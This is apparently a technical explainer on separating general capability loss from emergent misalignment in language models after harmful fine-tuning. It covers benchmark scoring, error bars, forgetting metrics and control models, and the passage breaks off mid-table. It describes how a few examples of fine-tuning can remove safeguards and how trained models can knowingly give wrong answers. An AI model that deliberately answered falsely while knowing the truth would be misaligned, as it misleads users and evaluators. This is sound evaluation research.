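# Capability loss after safety-degrading fine-tuning: telling general degradation from changed knowledge

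## What a fall in multiple-choice accuracy can mean

Safety-degrading fine-tuning is further training that, intentionally or not, makes a language model more harmful or less honest. Researchers who study such models usually test their general ability too, often with a multiple-choice exam, and the score often falls after the fine-tuning. A lower score may mean that the training replaced true facts with false ones, weakened the model's reasoning, or only changed how the model words its answers.

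Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand pieces of bad medical advice, and its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, drops from 70% to 65%. The drop could mean that the training damaged the model, in which case anything alarming it now writes may also be a result of that damage. It could also mean that the model learned to mislead people and now gives false answers on tests too.

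In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, either on incorrect advice or on answers written in the voice of an evil character. Training on incorrect advice lowered MMLU accuracy across the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. Training on the evil character's answers left accuracy almost unchanged and produced far more misaligned behaviour. They conclude that misalignment is not a matter of lost capability. That seems right for the evil-character models, but it leaves open why the models trained on incorrect advice lost accuracy.

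### The training

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that answer more probable, even if it is false or harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary training sets with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards, though less.

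Many experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W₀, so the layer computes (W₀ + BA)x instead of W₀x. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank (the inner dimension that B and A share) of 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B begins at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before the fine-tuning under study.

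A model fine-tuned with LoRA can lose knowledge even though W₀ is unchanged, because the model being tested uses the sum W₀ + BA, and BA can distort or cancel what W₀ contributes. LoRA guarantees only that anyone who has kept BA separate can remove it.

Some of this training causes emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models trained to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues produced it by training models on wrong advice in health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other fields. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per field and, separately, a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and the subtle errors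 caused slightly more than the obvious ones. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment from incorrect advice, but they used different models and a definition that excludes answers that are merely incorrect.

### The examination

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Random guessing gets 25% right on average.

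"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark meant to test both knowledge and problem solving. Because it tests both, a lower score is hard to interpret. In one Professional Medicine item, a surgeon removes a man's thyroid because of cancer and ties off several vessels in the left side of his neck. The man's blood calcium is low afterward, and the model must choose which damaged vessel explains this. Low calcium after such an operation suggests that the parathyroid glands have lost their blood supply. That supply comes mainly from the inferior thyroid artery, which is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, option C. A model can miss this item because it lacks one of these three facts, or because it has all three but fails to connect them.

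Evaluators score a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. In letter scoring, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator checks how probable the model makes A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as the answer, and the model writes nothing. In the other method, the model writes a response, usually with a chain of thought (its reasoning before the answer), and a program extracts the chosen letter from the text.

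The two methods can give very different scores. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first letter and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral model of similar size scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These models are now long out of date, but Gemma's twenty-point gap came from the marking alone. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that letter scoring is also more sensitive to prompt layout and more biased towards particular options. A fall of five points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it and whether the evaluator used the same method before and after the training.

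### Chance, and five other explanations

Sampling error is the first explanation to check, because it is easy to test and, if it accounts for the fall, no other explanation is needed. If a model would correctly answer 70% of all possible questions in a subject, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a different 100 could easily give a score five points higher or lower. On the full test, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a five-point fall is almost certainly real.

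If the fall is real, the training may have caused *overwritten knowledge*, in which a false fact from the training data replaces the true one. For example, the bad advice may have repeatedly included the claim that a branch of the external carotid artery supplies the parathyroid glands, so the model now picks option B. It would make the same mistake however the question was worded, including in a plain anatomy question with no patient.

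With *hidden knowledge*, the true fact is still in the weights, but ordinary prompting no longer produces it. The model picks B here too, but it returns to C when the evaluator rephrases the question or briefly trains it on correct answers about another subject, such as geography. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change how a model uses a stored fact without changing the fact itself. In *Represented but misread* (2026), two base models judged negated statements about cities and countries poorly, although a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could separate the true ones from the false. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers, while the probe's accuracy stayed at its ceiling throughout. Fine-tuning improved the models' use of stored facts in this case, but it can presumably also impair it.

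*Reasoning damage* is a reduced ability to work through several steps to an answer, whatever the subject. The model correctly answers separate questions about low calcium, the parathyroid glands and the thyrocervical trunk, but fails the surgical case that combines them. A model can state a fact and fail to apply it even without harmful training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but still completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

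A model may also have picked up *learned wrong answering*, a habit of giving false answers although it still ranks the true one higher. For example, it may argue confidently for B while its letter probabilities favour C, the correct answer. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports this split in models trained on false answers. Unlike ignorance, this habit can push a score well below the 25% expected from guessing, because a model that avoids the right answer more often than chance must in some way be identifying it.

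*Format failure* covers answers marked wrong because the scorer cannot parse them or because the model ignored the instructions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a scoring program that accepts an answer only if the text, or its last non-empty line, begins with the correct option's letter. Suppose the correct option is C, "A branch of the thyrocervical trunk", and the model replies with those words but leaves out the letter. The program marks the reply wrong because it begins with A instead of C. Training on conversational advice, in which no answer opens with an option letter, makes replies without the letter more likely.

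The explanations lead to different predictions, at least in their pure forms. "Brief retraining" in the table means a small amount of further training on correct answers that do not include the facts under test.

| Explanation | Medical items | Other items | Letter scoring | Long mathematics problems | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten knowledge | Fall, mostly on facts that the training data contradicted | Little change | Falls about as much as written answers | Little change | Lost facts stay lost |
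| Hidden knowledge | Fall, varying with the wording of the question | Fall if the suppression spreads | Usually falls too | Little change, unless the suppression spreads | Fast recovery, including facts absent from the retraining data |
| Reasoning damage | Fall on case questions; simple recall holds | The same, worst in calculation | Falls less than written answers | Large fall, growing with the number of steps | Uncertain; probably slow or partial |
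| Learned wrong answering | Fall, possibly below 25% | Fall if the habit spreads | Falls less than written answers, or not at all | Wrong results, often from one false step in otherwise sound work | Fast recovery |
| Format failure | Fall in proportion to unreadable answers | About the same fall | Little change | Fall that disappears when a person marks the answers | Fast recovery, even if the data teach only the format |

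The column for medical items does little to distinguish the explanations, because they all predict a fall there, even though most people would look first at accuracy in the subject of the training data. Accuracy on other subjects is more informative. The models that Su and colleagues trained on incorrect advice lost accuracy in every subject group they report. Overwritten knowledge alone can hardly explain this, unless the advice happened to contradict facts in all of those groups. The result does not distinguish between the remaining explanations.

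Hidden knowledge and learned wrong answering are the hardest pair to tell apart because accuracy should recover quickly in both cases. They differ in whether the model ranks the true option higher at the moment it gives the false one, which an evaluator has to measure directly. Real models may also have several faults at once, such as a few overwritten facts about drug doses and a general loss of formatting.

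### Why the cause matters

A model that has lost knowledge can be mistaken for a misaligned one. Most studies of emergent misalignment ask the model open-ended questions and have another language model grade the replies. A model that has lost its grasp of pharmacology may recommend a dangerous dose, and the reply alone doesn't show the grader whether the cause is lost knowledge or misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that studies seldom check a broad range of capabilities, although fine-tuning is known to erode general reasoning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological jokes and similar material. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, got a similar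 result with Qwen3-4B and several ordinary training sets. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the usual method overcounts misalignment.

None of this proves that damage produced those answers. Qi and colleagues had already shown that harmless training can also weaken a model's safeguards, and if that happened here, some of the misaligned answers would be genuine. But when a model has also lost accuracy, a low rate of misaligned answers is weak evidence of any change in disposition. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that "a damaged model can read as misaligned on any evaluation", and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) excludes loss of capability from its definition of emergent misalignment.

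The opposite mistake is to dismiss a misaligned model as merely damaged. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained twelve models on reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned, and seven also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable product of training for too long. They have a good case for insecure code, where stopping early usually prevented misalignment with little loss in task performance. With the medical data, misalignment appeared early, and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. Even if these models were overtrained, that does not make them safer to use. General damage is also not an obvious explanation for the five models whose TruthfulQA scores did not fall.

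The cause of a fall in accuracy matters most in practice when the model still stores the right answer. Someone who judges such a model incompetent will underestimate what it can do once a different prompt or an hour of retraining restores its access to that knowledge. If the model has learned to give wrong answers, the lost points are a symptom of dishonesty, and a researcher who records them as a loss of capability has misread the evidence.

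## Sampling error, guessing and unreadable answers

Suppose a model answers 70% of a test correctly before fine-tuning and 68% afterwards. It may have lost 2% of the items and gained none, or lost 6% and gained 4%. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) define forgetting (F) as the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) as the share that go from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy is F − BT, so the two scores alone are not enough to work out F or BT.

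The best figures on how many answers can change while accuracy barely moves come from compressed models, which are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compression usually changed accuracy by two points or less, while 5% or more of the answers could change. Models with many changed answers also did clearly worse in longer conversations. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons from public test records. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of those they still got different items right. Training on bad advice presumably disturbs a model at least as much as compression does.

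### Error bars for a change in accuracy

F and BT also determine the sampling error. Give each item −1 if it went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if it stayed the same. The average of these numbers is BT − F and the average of their squares is F + BT, so their variance is F + BT − (F − BT)². For N items, the standard error of the change in accuracy is therefore

SE = √[(F + BT − (F − BT)²) / N]

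This is the formula that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* whenever two models answer the same questions, applied to answers scored as right or wrong.

With F = 6% and BT = 4%, the score falls by two points. On 1,140 items (20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects), the standard error of that fall is about 0.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. On a single subject with 100 items, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a two-point fall is very weak evidence of a real loss. An evaluator who has only the two scores must treat them as if they came from separate sets of questions. This raises the standard error on 1,140 items to 1.9 points, and the same fall can no longer be distinguished from chance.

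The formula assumes that the items are independent. Questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage will tend to get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of a single score tripled on one reading test and grew by a tenth on another.

Items can also change between right and wrong without any training, because a model that samples its written answers at random may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, this sampling noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the sampling noise. In an example of Miller's, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question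 cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Letter scoring avoids the problem because it involves no sampling.

An evaluator can measure this noise by testing the starting model twice and computing F and BT between the two tests, since the true change between them is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check. It also cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

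A claim that accuracy did not fall also needs error bars. Singh points out that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that two models are equivalent, since a small enough test will detect nothing. To show that a change is smaller than some margin m, at the usual 5% level and with an 80% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 6.2 × (F + BT)/m² items, even if the true change is zero. When 10% of the items change between right and wrong, a two-point margin requires about 1,550 items and a one-point margin about 6,200. The full MMLU test has enough items for either margin, but a sample of a few hundred questions does not.

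### Variation between training runs

These error bars describe one fine-tuned model. To learn what training on bad medical advice does to models in general, a researcher also needs to know how much the results vary between runs of the same training. The random seed sets the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the initial values of the matrix A, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different weights.

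Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same test. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already drawn. They calculate that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

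Not all of that gap was a difference in ability. The low-scoring copy left out the answer line the prompt required in 41% of its responses, against 10% and 3% for the other two. In one logic task, which asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model had started to answer "unknown" where it used to answer "true", while its results on the other two kinds of statement hardly changed. A shift towards one answer in uncertain cases can evidently look like a collapse in reasoning.

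Other studies find much less variation. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on MMLU over three runs, for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, when random vectors replaced the training text. With only three runs in each study, neither figure is precise. The standard deviation in the Greek experiment was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The models, tests and training also differed, so an error bar from one experiment may not apply to another.

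Measures of harm also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions, five times per condition, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. Every condition made the models more harmful, but in the most variable condition, the share of requests fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A single run could therefore mislead a researcher about both the loss of accuracy and the increase in harmfulness.

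More test items do not reduce this variation. Wang explains that randomness in sampled answers affects each question separately, so the errors average out over a long test. A training seed produces one set of weights that answers every question, so its errors can all go in the same direction. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of a training effect estimated from one run is about √(SE² + σ²). In the example with 1,140 items, that is 1.0 points if σ is 0.3 and 4.5 points if σ is 4.4. An infinitely long test would still leave 4.4 points in the second case. Only more training runs reduce that part, and a comparison with a matched control needs more runs of both models, because the control is also trained.

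### Right answers by luck

Some items that go from right to wrong were lucky guesses before, so the model lost no knowledge on them. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the model either knows the answer to an item or picks one of the k options at random. Under this assumption, the number of guesses can be calculated from the number of wrong answers. If accuracy is a, the share of items answered correctly by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1), and the rest of a is knowledge. For example, an accuracy of 80% on four-option items means the model knew 73.3% of the answers and guessed 6.7% correctly.

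To find the forgetting that chance alone would produce, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The formula for BT_chance gives the same number. They subtract it from F and from BT, and replace any negative result with zero.

The following example, which is not in the paper but uses only its assumptions, shows that the correction is too small. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and the model learns nothing new. The share of items it knows then falls from 73.3% to 60%.

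| Items | Share of the test | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before and after | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Known before, guessed after | 13.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Guessed both times | 26.7% | 5% | 5% |
| Whole test | 100% | 15% | 5% |

So forgetting (F) is 15% and backward transfer (BT) is 5%. The formula gives a chance level of 6.7% × 30% = 2%. Subtracting this leaves 13% forgetting and 3% backward transfer. But the model learned nothing, so the corrected backward transfer should be zero.

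The 30% is the wrong error rate to use here because it covers the whole test, including the 60% of items that the model still knows. The model did not know the items it got right by luck before training, so when it guesses on them again, it is wrong 75% of the time. The chance level should be 6.7% × 75% = 5%, which would bring the backward transfer to zero. The 13% for forgetting is close to the true loss of 13.3% only because two errors nearly cancel. The correction removes too few unlucky guesses, and F leaves out the lost items that the model now guesses right.

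The same assumptions allow a better estimate, based on the items the model gets wrong both times. With four options and independent guesses, an item the model never knew comes out wrong twice with probability 9/16. In the example, 15% of the items are wrong both times, so the share the model never knew is 15% × 16/9 = 26.7%. By luck, 3/16 of those items should change in each direction, which is the missing 5%. Subtracting this 5% from F and multiplying by 4/3, to include the lost items that the model guessed right, gives a loss of 13.3%. The same steps give a gain of zero. An evaluator who can compute F and BT already has the data for this estimate.

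Both corrections assume that models guess independently and at random, which is doubtful. Singh's comparisons on MMLU had a median starting accuracy of 49%. If compressed models guessed afresh on everything they did not know, about 25% of the items should have changed between right and wrong even with no loss of knowledge. The median share that changed was 14%. A model that is unsure of an answer evidently tends to keep the same preference after compression, and a fine-tuned copy probably keeps many of the starting model's preferences too. Correcting for independent guesses would then subtract too much. The correction makes even less sense for learned wrong answering, which is not guessing. It is safest to report F and BT uncorrected, next to the F and BT from two tests of the starting model.

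Harmon and colleagues used their correction in a study of almost 30 combinations of a model and a training method, on 12 public benchmarks. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. All the training was of ordinary kinds, intended to make the models more useful:

- Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere.
- Instruction tuning, and reasoning training that started from a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), caused low to moderate forgetting. It was worse in the groups of tests that they call culture and knowledge. Gains were larger, especially in mathematics and logic.
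- Reasoning training that started from an instruction-tuned model changed little when the dataset was small. With large datasets the results varied, and no single factor explained them.

Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging the weights from before and after training, which some researchers recommend as a remedy, did not reliably help.

The main result of low forgetting holds despite the flaw in the correction, because under the paper's own assumptions the correction overstates forgetting when a model has lost little. Small gains are less reliable, because a model that stays at 70% on a four-option test and guesses afresh each time would show 4.5% backward transfer after the correction, with no change in its knowledge. The spike in culture also calls for some caution, since that group has only two tasks, sports understanding and movie recommendation.

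The study is useful mostly as a baseline for safety-degrading fine-tuning. Ordinary training at much larger scale often leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a large F after a few thousand examples of bad advice would need a specific explanation. Harmon and colleagues add that F may include hidden knowledge as well as lost knowledge.

### Answers the scorer cannot read

When Harmon and colleagues read the responses of the models that seemed to forget most, they often found format failures. Some models trained on code answered a simple factual question and then wrote a program with the answer somewhere inside it. Others replied with a number instead of a letter when the answer options were numbers. The models further pretrained on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal when given a plain chat prompt, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples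 to show the format.

How much of this becomes lost accuracy depends on the program that extracts the answer. Strict extraction accepts only the requested form, such as a last line reading "Answer: C". Flexible extraction searches the whole response for a possible answer, often the last number or option letter. Singh scored the same responses to GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, with two extraction rules. Accuracy was 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other, a larger difference than any effect of compression in the paper.

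Flexible extraction also makes errors. If a model writes "The answer is C, although many people would choose B", a rule that takes the last letter records B. Flexible extraction can also hide a real change in behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used single-digit answers to train three models to give low ratings to a chosen human value, such as benevolence or security. With flexible extraction, average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and they reasonably conclude that the training did not badly damage the models' arithmetic. But training on single-digit answers could easily change how a model lays out a solution, and nobody can tell whether it did without a strict score. MMLU accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.3 points, and flexible extraction on GSM8K does not explain that drop.

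An evaluator should therefore report the share of unreadable answers separately. Suppose strict accuracy falls from 70% to 65% while the unreadable share rises from 1% to 7%. If every unreadable answer were correct, accuracy would have risen from 71% to 72%. If none were, it would have fallen by five points. The evaluator can't narrow that range using the strict scores, so someone has to check the unreadable answers by hand.

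Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how much unreadable answers can affect a score. The released version of their Qwen model scored 83.3% in mathematics after the Greek training, compared with 92.9% for the starting model. It left out the requested answer line in 18% of its responses, and the backup text search recovered only some of those answers. Among responses that contained the line, accuracy was 95.8% after training and 96.0% before, so nearly the whole loss disappears. On commonsense questions, the same comparison reduces the drop from 6.6 points to 4.0, which leaves more than half of it unexplained.

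That comparison could favor the fine-tuned model. If the model tends to leave out the answer line on questions it finds hard, the remaining questions are easier than the full set. Asking the same questions again in a form that leaves less room for error avoids this problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 fine-tuned versions scored lower on commonsense questions, by three points on average. When they repeated the questions with a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Finding the loss in all 12 models had ruled out chance, but the same measurement fault affected every one of them.

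Letter scoring produces no unreadable answers, but a change in how the model begins its replies can still distort the results. If the fine-tuned model now tends to start with a sentence, all four letters may be very improbable, and their ranking may be a poor guide to the answer it would write. An easy way to check for this is to compare the combined probability of the four letters before and after training.

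A test of instruction following can give a more general warning. IFEval is a set of about 540 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The instructions require little factual knowledge, so the test is suitable even for models trained on false facts. If the IFEval score drops together with accuracy, an evaluator should inspect the unreadable answers before concluding anything about knowledge. The drop alone does not establish format failure, since a generally damaged model would also follow instructions less well. Format failure is also possible when the score holds steady, because a model can keep to a word limit and still stop writing "Answer: C". IFEval is also too short to detect small changes. Singh calculates from the variation among compressed models that an evaluator would typically need about 800 such prompts to show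 that a score had stayed within two points.

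## Control models and what they subtract

Suppose a model scores five points lower after training on bad medical advice, and an evaluator has ruled out sampling error and unreadable answers. Good medical advice might have lowered the score just as much, because any further training changes weights that the model also uses for history and algebra. To check, the evaluator can train another copy of the original model on different data and compare the two.

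### What each comparison isolates

The simplest comparison is with the starting model, before the fine-tuning under study. The difference in accuracy between the two models includes every effect of the fine-tuning, including those of the false content, the medical subject, the style of the answers and the number of training steps. Comparing with a matched control instead removes most of these effects. A matched control is a copy of the starting model trained on the same prompts with the same settings, but with correct or harmless answers. Apart from chance, any difference in accuracy between it and the harmful model comes from the answers they were trained on.

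If doctors wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, however, comparing models trained on each also picks up the effect of the author. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o write both. Authorship can matter even when the text is harmless. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed ordinary instruction data into harmful training sets to keep models from becoming misaligned. The added data tended to make the models' answers less coherent, so they also tried having the starting model write the added answers. The same concern applies to who wrote the chains of thought in a training set.

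The control model's training answers also need to match those of the model being tested in length and format. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on several harmless tasks. Two of the tasks had answers of a single letter or word, and some models trained on them began answering questions about dangerous topics with a single character. An automated safety judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A model trained on one-letter answers would be a poor control for one trained on paragraphs of advice, even if the questions were the same.

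| The harmful model compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The starting model | Everything the fine-tuning did |
| A matched control | The content of the answers, including any difference in style |
| A matched control whose answers also have the same style, length and author | The falsity or harmfulness of the answers |
| A model trained on equally false answers in another domain | The subject of the training data |
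| A model trained on harmless but strange answers | Harmfulness, as opposed to mere unfamiliarity |

Gupta and colleagues recommend including at least one control with unusual but benign data, and matching contrasting datasets on topic, length, tone and style. More broadly, they object that researchers often describe a model in human terms, for example as deceptive, before testing more ordinary explanations such as loss of capability.

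### Dividing the fall

With a matched control, an evaluator can divide the total fall in accuracy into two parts:

A_start − A_harmful = (A_start − A_control) + (A_control − A_harmful)

The part in the first bracket is due to fine-tuning as such, and the part in the second to the harmful or false content.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, ran a preliminary experiment to measure how much capability loss comes from fine-tuning itself. Training their model on correct answers to medical questions lowered its general accuracy on MMLU by 3.6 points, from 72.4% to 68.8%. The training did teach it some medicine, since its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%.

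Suppose a copy trained on wrong answers to the same questions had scored 67.0% (this figure is invented). The total fall would be 5.4 points, with 3.6 due to fine-tuning itself and 1.8 to the false content. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed all 5.4 points to the false answers, three times as much as the evidence supports.

A fall after training on correct answers undercuts the idea that false facts did the damage. Correct answers can't overwrite true facts with false ones, so the 3.6-point fall must have another cause, such as reasoning damage, hidden knowledge or format failure. That cause probably also lowered the score of the copy trained on wrong answers. If that copy had scored 68.8% too, there would be no further fall to attribute to overwritten knowledge.

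Even if the control and the harmful model have equal scores, they might have lost different items. For example, the control might miss more algebra questions while the harmful model misses more pharmacology questions. An evaluator can check this by taking the items the starting model answered correctly and counting how many only the control misses, how many only the harmful model misses, and how many both miss. A large overlap suggests a common cause. The evaluator can also do the subtraction separately for each subject.

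Chen and colleagues then repeated the training on correct answers with *preventive steering*, a method meant to stop a model from acquiring a bad trait. As Kaczér and colleagues explain it, researchers have the model answer questions under an "evil" system prompt and again under a helpful one. The average difference in its internal activity between the two is a persona vector for evil. Researchers add this vector to the model's activity at one layer during training and remove it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it.

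The steered model scored 72.3%, almost the same as before training, and its rate of medical mistakes also fell to 4%. The model could evidently learn better medicine without losing 3.6 points. Steering does not seem to have protected the model merely by stopping it from learning, although Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with an evil vector could prevent a model from learning tasks by reinforcement learning.

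It is harder to explain why steering would help here. Training on correct medical answers had no obvious tendency to make the model evil, so there was little for the vector to prevent. Perhaps adding a strong vector changes which weights the training adjusts, in which case a random vector of the same size might work as well. The difference could also be due to chance, because the experiment compares single training runs. A gap of 3.5 points would be large if runs vary as little as they did in the random-vector study on MMLU, but not if they vary as much as the Greek reasoning models did.

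Chance also affects the division because the control's score appears in both parts, with opposite signs. If an unlucky seed lowers that score by two points, the part due to fine-tuning as such looks two points too large and the part due to content looks two points too small. The total stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the error. With n runs of each model, training noise alone gives the content part a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is again the standard deviation between runs. With one run of each model and a σ of 4.4 points, the standard error is 6.2 points, which is more than the whole fall in this example.

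### When the control improves

A matched control can also end up better than the starting model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure code, then tested both alongside the original. Their scores can be used to split each fall from the original to the insecure-code model into two parts, the change from the original to the secure-code model and the difference between the two trained models. Higher scores are better on every test, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

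| Test | Starting model | Secure code | Insecure code | Total fall | Due to fine-tuning as such | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 24.5 | 1.4 | 23.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 12.0 | −7.5 | 19.5 |
| Their alignment benchmark | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% | 14.8 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| Machiavelli (ethical choices) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% | 17.7 | 3.8 | 13.9 |

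On most of these tests, the secure-code model did slightly worse than the starting model, and the subtraction works as intended. On TruthfulQA, however, it did 7.5 points better. Schreiber and Goldstein report the 19.5-point gap between the two trained models as the increase in misalignment. That figure is correct, but it includes the secure-code model's 7.5-point gain. The insecure-code model's own loss of capability is the 12.0 points by which its accuracy fell below GPT-4o's.

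A control model trained on several thousand correct medical answers may learn some medicine. Its lead over the harmful model on a knowledge test then comes partly from questions that the starting model could not answer correctly. An evaluator should therefore always report the starting model's score next to the other two.

Subtraction can also hide damage. If training on secure code and training on insecure code each lower a model's score by ten points, the difference between them is zero even though both models are much worse. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge this limitation and note that alignment did fall in some of their models after training on secure code. Among their open models, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but starting alignment hardly predicted the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code models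 (r = −0.15). They suggest that well-aligned models may simply lose more from any fine-tuning. Without the secure-code control, they could easily have mistaken this for a special vulnerability to insecure code.

This control is also flawed because the standard secure-code dataset shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset, as Domingues and colleagues point out. The two datasets have the same subject and format, but a difference between models trained on them may come partly from the prompts.

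### Eight models and thirteen datasets

The largest set of matched controls is in EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built to measure emergent misalignment separately from capability loss. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, using LoRA for one pass through the data, which produced 104 harmful models. Most of the datasets contain wrong advice or wrong answers in fields such as law, finance, medicine and mathematics. Every dataset has a control, and each control uses the same prompts as its harmful dataset except the one for insecure code, for the reason above.

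Capability was measured with three tests that need no judge: ARC-Challenge (school-level multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic reasoning) and IFEval (instruction following). A model's capability change is the average change across the three scores, in percentage points. If the average falls by more than five points while misalignment rises, the result is flagged as potentially confounded by lost capability.

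Averaged over the datasets, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85. None of the other six models lost more than 1.7. The average loss over all 104 harmful models was 1.36 points, but this describes almost none of them well. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B account for the entire loss, and the other six gained about 0.3 points on average.

These changes are all relative to the starting model, so an evaluator can't use the five-point flag to determine whether harmful content caused the loss. Ministral might have lost just as much if it had been fine-tuned on correct answers. The controls gained 0.14 points on average, which suggests otherwise. The average fall of 1.36 points therefore splits into a 0.14-point gain from fine-tuning itself and a 1.50-point loss from the content of the answers.

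In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning on correct medical answers alone lowered the score by 3.6 points. The medical dataset in EMERGE comes from the same team, so the data probably do not explain the difference. The tests differ, the EMERGE figure is an average over many models and subjects, and the training settings may also differ. Fine-tuning evidently does not lower scores by a fixed amount that a researcher could look up and subtract, so each study needs its own control.

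#### Losses that the average hides

The results for individual datasets are more informative than the overall average. These figures are for the harmful models, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models:

| Training data | ARC | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal answers | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
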